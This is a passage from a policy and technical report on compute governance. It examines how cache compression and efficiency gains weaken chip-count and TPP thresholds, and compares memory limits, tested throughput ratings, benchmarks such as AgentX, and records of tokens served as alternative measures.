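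Both figures are upper bounds, because real 4-bit formats need some space for scales and often leave the most sensitive layers uncompressed. With the 3.4-fold saving in Red Hat's study, the server could hold about 45 sessions. The output calculation also leaves out decompression.

For short chats, compressing the cache makes arithmetic the limit. A chat of 2,048 tokens takes 0.67 GB with a 16-bit cache, so 849 fit. Each step takes 24 milliseconds of reading and 8 of arithmetic, and the server produces about 36,000 tokens per second. With a 4-bit cache, 3,397 chats fit. The reading time stays the same, but the arithmetic takes 32 milliseconds because there are four times as many chats. Output rises to about 105,000 tokens per second, almost three times as much. If the operator uses 16-bit arithmetic, which takes twice as long, output rises by only about half.

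### Why there is no single conversion factor

The gain also depends on how many sessions the operator runs at once. If the number stays the same and reading is the bottleneck, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* gives this formula:

speedup = (weights + caches) ÷ (weights + caches ÷ compression factor)

Compressing the cache doesn't shrink the weights, so an operator who runs few sessions to give each user a fast response gains less. The table applies the calculation to eight H100s running Llama 3.1 70B, again without the cost of decompression:

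| Use | Change in cache format | Sessions | Tokens per second | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions, memory full | 16 to 4 bits | 13 to 53 | 550 to 2,200 | 4 times |
| Short chats, memory full | 16 to 4 bits | 849 to 3,397 | 36,000 to 105,000 | 3 times |
| Long sessions, memory full | 8 to 4 bits | 26 to 53 | 1,100 to 2,200 | 2 times |
| One long session | 16 to 4 bits | 1 | 240 to 330 | 1.4 times |
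| One short chat | 16 to 4 bits | 1 | About 380 | Less than 1% |

A regulator therefore can't multiply a chip count by a fixed factor to allow for compression. In this example, the factor could be from one to four, or below one if decompression takes more time than it saves in reading the cache. It depends on the length of the conversations, the response speed users expect and the format in which the operator already stores the cache.

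Combining methods makes the calculation harder still, because the savings in space multiply but the speedups don't. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* calculates that for one session of 512,000 tokens on a B200, shrinking the cache eightfold makes generation 1.91 times as fast, and dropping half the tokens makes it 1.37 times as fast. Doing both makes it 2.05 times as fast, not the 2.6 times that multiplying the two speedups would suggest.

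Models designed to store a small cache have less to gain from these methods. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, only 10 of the 40 attention layers have a cache that grows, so compression can shrink only those layers' caches. AMD's version of TurboQuant doesn't yet work with latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 use. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already stores its long-term cache in about 4 bits, so switching to a 4-bit format would save almost nothing.

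## Whether efficiency gains make a fixed threshold obsolete

Models, cache formats and serving code keep improving, so a fixed limit that restricts serving today may restrict it much less in a few years. Defenders of chip counts can reply that the gains reach everyone, that companies use the freed capacity for heavier use, or that training benefits less than serving. How strong these replies are depends on what the limit is meant to achieve.

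### How a fixed limit drifts

Suppose the number of tokens a device can serve, with a model of constant quality, grows by a factor g each year. After t years, a fixed limit permits g^t times as much service:

permitted service after t years = permitted service today × g^t

The table applies this to a limit that allows 1,000 agents today, at two hypothetical rates:

| Years from now | Agents if g = 1.5 | Agents if g = 3 |
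|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 7,594 | 243,000 |

Permitted service doubles about every 20 months at the lower rate and in less than eight months at the higher one.

For a limit in TPP, g is the product of a hardware factor and a software factor. Newer chips may serve more per unit of TPP, and better models and software raise the output of chips the owner already has. If the hardware factor were 1.5 and the software factor 2, g would be 3.

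By Li's figures, hardware alone increased the world's capacity for agent work per unit of 8-bit speed by a factor of about 1.8 in a year. The capacity allowed under a fixed TPP limit would grow somewhat less, because TPP takes into account the newest chips' 4-bit arithmetic.

A constant rate is only an assumption, and cache compression alone could not sustain one. Switching from a 16-bit to a 4-bit cache raises output at most fourfold, and an operator can do it only once. Tripling every year for five years would require a 243-fold gain, so about 60-fold would have to come from elsewhere, such as smaller models, new attention designs or faster chips. Gains also come in jumps. DeepSeek's cache per token shrank 27-fold in less than a year, but the next model might not shrink it at all.

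### What the 13-fold fall in prices measures

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. That is far above both hypothetical rates. If a drafter used 13 as g, a fixed limit would appear to permit about 370,000 times as much service after five years.

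The estimate is in dollars per benchmark score, so applying it directly to a chip limit would be a mistake. When chips get cheaper, a dollar buys more service, but a company at its TPP limit can't run any more agents than before. The cheapest model that reaches a given score also changes over time. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 cost 30 cents per question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did as well for 0.04 cents per question, 725 times less. Cheaper hardware, a better-trained small model and better serving software could all have contributed, and cache compression is only one part of the software.

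Prices also depend on what a company chooses to charge. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% about a month after announcing the model (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026). Without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost. The dates suggest that the 725-fold fall includes this cut, which would account for a factor of five. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run the model in that month, but that can't be inferred from the price alone.

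Roodman and Bye also find that prices fall 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They assumed that models with public weights sell at close to cost, since any company with enough chips can offer them. Comparing all models with these open ones gives the effect of shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open models' rate by the annual improvement in hardware prices, and attributed what was left to algorithms:

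| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| From smaller profit margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| From algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The last row gives the closest published estimate of the software part of g. Gundlach and colleagues define algorithms broadly, to include better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, so the figure doesn't isolate cache compression either. It is also very uncertain. The 90% interval for the science test runs from 1.5 to 6.8, which over five years compounds to between 9 and 14,000 times as much service. The estimate covers only models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared. With all open models included, the factor fell to 0.85, which would mean no progress.

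*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used about 21,000 posted prices and found a slower fall. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year, and the price of a given level of quality roughly halved. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changed the quality-adjusted rate by a factor of about 1.6. These estimates differ so much that any of them would be a weak basis for a legal formula. All of them show the cost of a given quality falling, so what a fixed limit allows probably does change over time, but nobody can state the rate with confidence.

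### Gains that reach everyone

A count could still be useful if efficiency raised everyone's capacity equally. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this for training:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into the performance of the trained model. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

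Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with large, medium and small budgets. The developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first, and the others follow as costs fall. By then, the first developer can usually train something better. Its lead may shrink if models reach a point where better performance has little use. But even then, it could use its larger supply of chips to run more copies of a model, or faster ones, for defence.

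Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this reasoning to international agreements. They propose adding to AI chips a security processor that could prove how the owner uses the chips or block forbidden uses. They also reply to critics who say that limits based on computing power will fail as algorithms improve. The same algorithms, they argue, usually improve the largest models too, so "compute rich" actors stay ahead and can use their models to counter the dangers from weaker ones. An agreement would therefore need to govern the most advanced models of the day, but would not have to hold everyone's capabilities below a fixed level forever.

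Efficiency gains that apply to every chip are a weak objection to export controls whose aim is to keep one country ahead of another. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a new cache format doubled what every chip could serve, the ratio would still be about seven to one.

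A fixed number of chips is a poor measure of relative advantage because supply keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued for three years, a limit of 12,000,000 TPP would shrink to about a sixteenth of its current size relative to quarterly sales. The limit would become stricter compared with what rivals could buy, even as efficiency gains increased the number of agents it permitted. A percentage limit, such as the 50% cap on exports of H200-class chips, would keep pace with supply, but efficiency gains would still increase the number of agents it permitted.

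The ratio of chips is also misleading if only one side has the better methods. Published methods spread quickly. Zandieh and colleagues announced TurboQuant on March 24, 2026, and Chakrabarti and colleagues had described a version for AMD's chips by June 11. But Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread mainly through leaks, staff changing employers, and competitors finding the same idea independently.

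Keeping efficiency gains secret probably helps the leaders in most cases, since they employ the most researchers. It could also help a country with few chips, which has a strong reason to use them efficiently. If China found a way to serve seven times as many users per chip and kept it secret, it could match the United States in serving capacity with about a seventh as many chips.

### Dangers that don't depend on who is ahead

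A chip limit that only preserves a government's relative advantage does little to cap an absolute danger. Suppose a government wants to prevent any private group from running more than 1,000 hacking agents at once, and sets a chip limit to match. If service per chip triples each year, a group at the limit could run 9,000 after two years. The government's capacity would have grown as fast, which might improve its defences, but it would still face nine times as many attackers.

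In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. By Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, the best closed models are still six to seven months ahead of GLM-5.3. Aarne and Petrie would expect the leaders to stay ahead, but anyone with enough chips can now run a model with this ability, and better serving software would let them run more copies.

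The leaders' head start gives defenders some time. Whether that is enough depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues think that advanced models could help find software flaws before weaker models exploit them, but that biotechnology may favour the attacker. Even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

The argument also works less well for a treaty that tries to stop progress. Aarne and Petrie rely on well-supplied actors continuing to develop better models under supervision. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would forbid large training runs everywhere, so no one could rely on steadily improving models for defence. Its limits would have to keep capabilities below a certain level, which is the task Aarne and Petrie hope to avoid.

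### Savings spent on heavier use

Another defence of chip counts is that operators won't use efficiency gains to serve more people. They might instead give each agent a longer context or let it reason for longer, which economists call a rebound. The number of agents could then stay the same even as each chip became more efficient.

After Google announced TurboQuant in March 2026, some investors concluded from its claimed sixfold saving in cache memory that AI companies would need less memory. AlgeriaTech's *The Memory Wall Holding Back LLM Deployment* (2026) reports that the next day SK Hynix's shares fell 6.23%, Samsung's 4.8% and Kioxia's nearly 6%. Analysts disagreed, pointing out that demand for memory depends on much more than the cache and that cheaper requests could lead companies to deploy more AI. One day of share prices is weak evidence of who was right, but later evidence supports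 the analysts' view that use would grow.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on production servers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Zhu estimates that the price of a completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that this cost can rise even as token prices fall. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the total cost rises tenfold.

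The rebound is therefore real, but it doesn't reduce the number of sessions operators could serve. In the best case, a 4-bit cache lets eight H100s hold 53 long Llama sessions instead of 13. With a model that allowed contexts four times as long, the owner could use all the saved memory for longer contexts and still run 13. But the owner could later return to shorter sessions and run four times as many, without buying a chip or telling anyone. A limit intended to prevent a sudden surge of hacking agents has to allow for that possibility.

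High demand also makes operators more likely to use all their capacity, so a company that frees memory while customers are waiting for tokens will probably fill it immediately. An agent that keeps more of its work in context may also accomplish more, so total work could rise even if the number of agents stays the same.

### Limits on training

Chip counts are better suited to limiting training than serving, because pretraining, the main stage of training, doesn't use an attention cache in the way serving does. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the tokens of existing text. It processes many tokens together, as it does when reading a prompt, so arithmetic speed matters more than it does in writing answers. A better cache format would hardly change how many operations a cluster performs in a year.

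Developers then usually continue with reinforcement learning, reinforcing the model's successful attempts at problems. Gundlach and colleagues note that this requires the model to write large volumes of text. The cluster is in effect serving the model during this stage, so a smaller cache can speed up the training. According to Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden*, reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Longer outputs need larger caches, so serving software may matter more to training as developers do more reinforcement learning.

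Pretraining also becomes more efficient for reasons unrelated to the cache. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the threefold yearly gain in serving efficiency is close to the rate for pretraining. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^25 operations three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train today. A model trained just under the European threshold could then match one trained today with well over California's current threshold of 10^26.

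A chip count is a reasonable guide to how many training operations an owner can perform, but the same number of operations can produce more capable models over time. The remedy is to lower the threshold, whatever unit it uses.

### Revising the threshold

Drafters could keep permitted service constant by writing the rule to divide the limit by g each year. At the lower hypothetical rate, the 12,000,000 TPP limit on rented computing power would fall to about 3,600,000 after three years, enough for 224 H100s instead of 757. At the higher rate, it would fall to about 440,000 after three years, enough for 28 H100s, and to 49,000 after five years, less than the TPP of one GB300.

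These figures show why a schedule is hard to set. The effect of a small error in g grows every year, and companies that know their own efficiency gains have little reason to report them if the result is a lower limit. A falling limit would also make some owners give up chips they had bought lawfully, and it would eventually reach small machines. Aarne and Petrie think that most agreements could exempt consumer chips, which are hard to recall and which large companies rarely use in bulk. That exemption would become harder to defend if a few such chips could run a dangerous number of agents.

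One government can revise its rules without anyone else's consent, and this has sometimes worked. According to Aarne and Petrie, the October 2023 update of the US export rules appears to have covered the relevant AI chips, after which smuggling replaced legal ways around the controls. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on each change. Aarne and Petrie expect continuous renegotiation, with an international body that follows the technology and recommends changes. It would suggest tighter limits if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected, or looser ones if oversight works well. But the body couldn't physically stop a country with its own chip factories from ignoring a new threshold.

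They also suggest setting a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, since a registry costs little and makes it easier to extend oversight later. If the parties lowered a limit, inspectors would already know where the chips were. A treaty could also make yearly reductions automatic unless the parties voted to suspend them. The limit would then keep falling if the parties deadlocked, though countries might refuse to sign such a treaty.

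### Which aims a fixed count can serve

| Aim | How well a count serves it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a rival country's capacity below one's own | Tolerably, as a share of supply | Published gains reach both sides, but secret ones may not |
| Find large clusters for inspectors to monitor | Well | A low threshold still finds them as efficiency improves |
| Slow very large training runs | Tolerably, with regular reductions | Serving software hardly affects pretraining, but training also becomes more efficient |
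| Keep a dangerous capability out of general reach | Only for a time | Open models follow the leaders within months, and need fewer chips as efficiency improves |
| Cap the number of agents at work | Poorly | New models and software raise the number on the same chips |

A single rule may have several of these aims. If the US periodically lowers its limit on rented computing power, the limit could continue to slow a Chinese company's training runs abroad, but it will restrict running models less each time a more efficient model comes out.

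## Rating hardware by memory, bandwidth and tested throughput

Regulators could make a chip limit follow serving capacity more closely by adding limits on memory and data speeds to the limit on TPP, or by testing how many tokens each type of chip can serve. They could do either before anyone uses the chips, whereas metering the tokens an owner serves is possible only once the chips are in use.

### Combining several hardware limits

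A rule with several limits can cover only chips that exceed all of them, or any chip that exceeds at least one. The US export rule of October 2022 took the first approach, so Nvidia could keep selling chips in China after slowing their connections. Under the second approach, a chip that exceeds one limit is covered even if its other ratings are low.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Banks and five colleagues from both parties introduced in April, takes the second approach. It would require a licence to export a data-centre chip to China and several other countries if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800, a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB per second, or an interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its connections to other devices) of at least 1,100 GB per second. A chip below both bandwidth limits would still need a licence if its two bandwidths added up to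 1,700 GB per second or more. Nvidia's H20 has too low a TPP to meet the bill's tests of arithmetic speed, but it would need a licence because its memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit.

The April 2025 US licence requirement for the H20 used a similar test, based on memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two, according to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*.

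The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires laboratory tests for H200-class exports, which cover TPP, memory size and both kinds of bandwidth. A regulator could add up the same ratings for all the chips in a data centre.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would make owners register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends also requiring registration for clusters with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because clusters with equal arithmetic speed can have very different amounts of memory. Rahman rates the burden on other owners as low.

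### What a memory limit corrects

Sixteen H200s have the same TPP as 16 H100s, but they hold 2,256 GB of memory. With the added memory limit, an owner could have only nine H200s without registering them. Nine H200s can hold 27 full-length sessions of Llama 3.1 70B, almost the same as the 28 that fit on 16 H100s, while 16 H200s can hold 50.

The same correction would work for the US limit on rented computing power. Suppose the government added limits equal to the memory and bandwidth of 757 H100s, which are about 60.6 TB and 2,536 TB per second. The table shows how many chips of each type a company could rent, and how many Llama sessions of 131,072 tokens they could hold in groups of eight:

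| Chip | Chips within the TPP limit | Within the memory limit | Within the bandwidth limit | Sessions under TPP alone | Sessions under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,403 | 757 | About 1,240 | 3,900 | 1,222 |
| H100 | 757 | 757 | 757 | 1,222 | 1,222 |
| H200 | 757 | 429 | 528 | 2,256 | 1,272 |
| GB200 | 300 | 325 | 316 | 1,221 | 1,221 |
| GB300 | 200 | 210 | 316 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
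| H20 | 5,067 | 630 | 633 | 10,128 | 1,248 |

Under TPP alone, the largest number of sessions is about eight times the smallest. With all three limits, the difference is less than 7%. (The H20 figures assume that the rule counts H20s, which the current one appears not to do.)

In this example, the memory limit is the strictest for the A100, H200 and H20, and the TPP limit is the strictest for the GB200 and GB300. The bandwidth limit isn't the strictest for any of them, so a drafter concerned only with these chips could leave it out. It would matter for a chip with a small amount of very fast memory.

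The three limits still don't make the fleets equal in output. Their combined bandwidth ranges from about 1,500 TB per second for the A100s to 2,500 for the H100s, so they would generate long answers at different rates. The gap is wider for agent work, where the GB300 has a large advantage, probably mostly because of its connections to other chips.

A limit on interconnect bandwidth would only partly address this. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines interconnect bandwidth as the total rate at which a chip sends and receives data over all its connections, excluding those to other chips in the same package. The figure doesn't show how many chips are linked at that speed. GB300s are linked in groups of 72, and H100s normally in groups of eight. A drafter would therefore also need to account for group size, which owners can change when they install the chips.

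### Compression makes each gigabyte do more

With a 16-bit cache, memory limits a cluster of 16 H100s to 28 sessions and a cluster of nine H200s to 27. Switching to a 4-bit cache would ideally raise these limits to 112 and 111. The two clusters remain nearly equal, but each can hold about four times as many sessions with the same memory.

A new model can have a larger effect. Sixteen H100s can hold 13 sessions of 128,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, if the operator stores the weights in 8 bits. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they can hold about 380 because its cache is much smaller. A memory limit corrects for differences between chips, but it has the same weakness as TPP when the model or software changes.

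Operators can also add memory that the limit doesn't count. In *Benchmarking LMCache for Multi-Turn Agentic Workloads on AMD MI300X*, Luo (2026) replayed coding sessions on two AMD chips and moved part of the cache to the server's ordinary memory. With 32 users and contexts of about 100,000 tokens, the chips handled 2.3 times as many requests. At low loads, keeping the cache in high-bandwidth memory worked better.

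Counting ordinary memory as well as high-bandwidth memory would bring in many servers that have nothing to do with AI. A limit on high-bandwidth memory alone is easier to apply, but it leaves out ordinary memory, which is particularly helpful to agents.

### How benchmarks measure serving

Another approach is to run a model on the chips and measure what they produce. Two established benchmarks, InferenceX and MLPerf Inference, do this for companies that buy or rent hardware.

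The simpler tests in SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark use requests of a fixed length. *Benchmarking Inference Engines on Agentic Workloads* (Patel and Li, 2026) describes one setting with 1,000 prompt tokens and 8,000 output tokens. The testers then vary the number of simultaneous requests. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, does the same in a load test with 1,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It starts with one request at a time, doubles the number until it reaches 64, and then adds 64 at a time until total output stops rising.

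Fixed-length requests are easy to reproduce, but agents send a series of requests that build on one another. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis therefore added AgentX, a test that uses 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, the recording software kept the length and timing of each request and a coded record of which blocks of text recurred, but not the text itself. AgentX replays this pattern on the chips and measures their performance for one hour. A stored random seed sets each session's starting point, between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, so testers can repeat the run exactly.

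The load is very different from a chatbot's. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* gives a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent starts other agents to do part of the task. Most of the input repeats earlier text, so the result depends heavily on how well the software reuses the cache.

The MLPerf Inference benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium whose members include competing chip makers. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) explains that the benchmark reports both throughput and latency (the time users wait) for several kinds of use on servers and smaller devices, and calls MLPerf the de facto standard for comparing AI performance.

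These benchmarks rate a complete system. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* lists the accelerator, model, number format, serving software, cache settings and server layout as parts of what AgentX tests. A regulator who wants to rate a chip has to decide which of the other parts to hold constant.

A fixed-length test comes closer to rating the hardware alone than a replayed agent session does. According to SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, fixed-length results mostly reflect the chip and its low-level code, while a replayed session also tests how the system moves and reuses caches. SemiAnalysis describes a code change that raised output by 2.3% on fixed-length requests, and warns that the variation in agent sessions can hide such a gain. Replayed sessions are more relevant to a limit on agents, even though their results depend more on software.

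### Why the result is a curve

Neither kind of test gives a single number, because total output trades off against the speed each user receives. Larger batches raise total output but slow the response to each user, so *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) compares a system with large batches to a metro bus and one with small batches to a race car. Testers plot total output against speed per user, and every point on the resulting curve is a correct measurement.

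A regulator would need to choose the speed per user at which to measure throughput, and the choice can change how many chips a company may own. Suppose a limit allows the output of 300 GB200s. In SemiAnalysis's tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that equals the output of about 250 GB300s when each user receives 16 tokens per second, but only 106 when each receives 27. A TPP limit equal to 300 GB200s would allow 200 GB300s at either speed.

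Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* test finds the largest number of agents a system can serve while meeting set targets for response speed. *AI Hardware Benchmarking & Performance Analysis*, also from Artificial Analysis, describes how the software tries a number of agents, checks whether the answers are fast enough, and narrows the range until it finds the maximum. Forkast, a news site, reports that the targets range from 20 tokens per second with a first token within 10 seconds to 180 tokens per second with a first token within 3 seconds. The system must meet the time limits for at least 95% of requests.

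This format suits a government that wants to limit agents, because it gives results as a number of agents. Forkast reports that at 20 tokens per second, a GB300 rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt, roughly 20 times as many as H200s. The GB300's TPP per chip is only 3.8 times the H200's. A per-megawatt ratio isn't directly comparable with a per-chip ratio, but the result supports Epoch AI's estimate that TPP greatly understates the newer chip's capacity for agents.

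### An example of a legal definition

A rule based on a tested rating might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative:

The rating of a type of accelerator is the highest number of output tokens per second, per accelerator, that an approved laboratory measures on any system built from that type. The laboratory replays the reference sessions on the reference model for one hour, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. At least 75% of requests must receive 30 tokens per second or more, and at least 95% must receive a first token within 10 seconds. The laboratory may use any publicly available software, and any number format that keeps the model's accuracy within one percentage point of its 16-bit score. An owner's total is the sum of the ratings of all the accelerators it holds.

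The accuracy condition stops a laboratory from raising the rating with a cache format that makes answers less accurate, as 3-bit formats did in Red Hat's tests. The two speed conditions set the point on the curve at which the hardware is rated. The reference sessions fix the mix of reading and writing, because output tokens alone are a poor measure of throughput for agents that read hundreds of tokens for each one they write.

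Once the laboratory has rated a type of chip, an inspector only has to count chips and multiply:

owner's total = sum over all types of (number of chips × rating of that type)

The inspector doesn't need to see the owner's models or customers, but the total reflects what the chips could do in the laboratory's best setup, which may be better or worse than the owner's. For example, GB300s installed in ordinary eight-chip servers would get the same rating as GB300s in a rack of 72.

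### How the rating could mislead

Companies enter commercial benchmarks to get high scores. SemiAnalysis complains that they often submit software made specially for the test, so the scores don't reflect real performance. Under a legal limit, an owner would benefit from a low score. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on the setups that companies submit, and would need its own skilled staff to tune the software. This is why the example definition uses the highest result from any system.

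Manufacturers could also design a chip to run the reference model poorly but other models well. It would get a low rating and still be useful for serving. Testing each chip on two or three models with different designs and counting the best result would reduce this risk, but it would take more work.

Testing with public software is another weakness of the rating. Large AI companies write their own serving code, which the laboratory wouldn't have. If a company's code got twice as much output from its chips as the public software did, its official total would be half its real capacity. The rating would be most accurate for owners who use ordinary open-source software.

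Ratings go out of date even when no one tries to mislead. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes a software fix to how a server copies caches between chips. With five requests at once, the delay in the slowest 1% of cases fell from 26.74 seconds to 0.125 seconds. Delays of many seconds can make a system miss a target for time to first token, so the same chips might get a much higher rating after such a fix.

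The reference model also becomes outdated. *AA-AgentPerf* launched with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2 and has since changed models. Artificial Analysis remeasures systems as new software and model versions appear, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. A commercial tester can make such updates freely, but a regulator that makes them changes some owners' legal obligations.

### Choosing and renewing the reference

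Suppose a rule limits each owner to 1,000,000 reference tokens per second, and the laboratory rates a chip at 1,000. An owner may have up to 1,000 of these chips. The next year, the regulator adopts a more efficient reference model of similar quality, and the chip's rating rises to 3,000.

If the limit stays at 1,000,000, total service is capped at the same level as before, but the owner may keep only 333 chips and is far over the limit without having bought anything. If the regulator triples the limit, the owner may keep all 1,000 chips and serve three times as much as before. The regulator therefore has to decide whether the rule is meant to control service or hardware. This is harder if the new model triples the output of one type of chip and only doubles that of another, because no single adjustment then keeps every owner in the same position relative to the limit.

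The reference model would probably have to be open, since a laboratory can't run a closed one without the developer's cooperation. It should also be close in quality to the models people use for the work the government is worried about. A small model would give high ratings that are a poor guide to how many capable agents the chips could run.

Someone must have the authority to make these choices quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise training thresholds. It cites the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. Under the U.S. Senate bill, by contrast, officials could not change the technical limits until two years after the government sent Congress a required AI strategy, and they would then need a majority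 vote of an interagency committee. New models and software could change serving capacity several times over while they waited.

A tested rating could also help drafters update a TPP or memory limit without becoming the legal limit itself. Drafters who want to lower the limit as serving becomes more efficient need to know how fast efficiency is improving, and prices are a poor guide. A laboratory could test the same H100 server every year with the best public software and the most efficient open model of a given quality. If output rose by half, the panel could divide the limit by 1.5. Owners would still need to know only the ratings on their chips' data sheets. The test would miss private improvements, but it would measure serving directly and wouldn't depend on companies reporting their own gains.

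### More measures or a simpler rule

The argument for tracking hardware in more detail is that operations per second become a less useful measure as chip designs diverge. One design may do more useful work per counted operation than another, or keep its arithmetic units in use more of the time. Memory ratings have a similar problem. The US company Groq makes accelerators that have no high-bandwidth memory and hold the model in small, very fast memory on the processor itself. A total of high-bandwidth memory would leave these chips out, and the US definition of DRAM bandwidth wouldn't cover their on-chip memory either.

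A drafter could write separate limits for each kind of design, but would have to revise them whenever a new kind appeared. A tested rating avoids these revisions because it measures only the output. Artificial Analysis says it designed *AA-AgentPerf* to compare chips with either kind of memory fairly.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for fewer measures. They prefer limits on total operations or operations per second, and consider memory speed and interconnect bandwidth too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. They accept that both help determine what a cluster can do in practice, and would use them for secondary checks or investigations.

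Their proposal aims to stop large training runs, and arithmetic speed is a better guide to training capacity than to serving capacity. The objection is also weaker against memory than against tested output or interconnect speed. Tested output varies with the software and the load, and useful interconnect speed depends on how the owner links the chips, but a chip's memory is a fixed number on its data sheet, as easy to add up as TPP. If a rule is meant to restrict serving, adding one limit on total memory therefore seems worth the loss of simplicity. The argument for separate limits on bandwidth and interconnect speed is weaker, at least for groups of current Nvidia chips.

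Testing would cost far more than reading data sheets. SemiAnalysis uses close to 1,000 accelerators for a full run of InferenceX across all the types it covers, and spent more than $3 million on AgentX. A government could reuse the published sessions and software, but its laboratory would still need a full rack of each new system. A government that already regulates billions of dollars' worth of chips could afford this, though smaller parties to a treaty would have to trust someone else's results.

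The table compares the four measures. "After a software change" refers to whether the figure still predicts serving capacity, since the first three figures themselves stay the same:

| Measure | Prediction of serving capacity | After a software change | Ease of checking | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Poor, except between identical systems | Poor | Easy, once the rule defines a chip | Very low |
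| Aggregate TPP | Poor to fair; ignores memory and connections | Poor | Easy, from data sheets and a count | Low |
| TPP with limits on memory, bandwidth and interconnect | Fair; good for the number of long sessions, weaker for agent work on linked racks | Poor | Fairly easy, except for how owners link the chips | Low to moderate |
| Tested rating | Good for uses close to the reference | Fair with yearly renewal, poor without it | Difficult to establish, then as easy as counting | High for the laboratory, low for owners until ratings change |

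## Recording how much AI is actually served

Chip counts, TPP and tested ratings all describe what hardware could do. To find out how much AI a company is running, a government needs records of use. Unlike a chip count, these records change when the company installs a better model or more efficient software.

| Record | Who holds it | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens served | The company running the model | Text read and written | Size and ability of the model, unused capacity |
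| Chip-hours | The cloud provider, or the owner of the chips | How many chips a customer had, and for how long | What the chips did, and how efficiently |
| Simultaneous agents | The company running the agents | Tasks in progress | How much work each agent does |
| Energy | The data centre and its electricity supplier | Total activity at a site | How much of it was AI, and which models ran |

### Published token totals

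Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the company's monthly total across all its services at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that.

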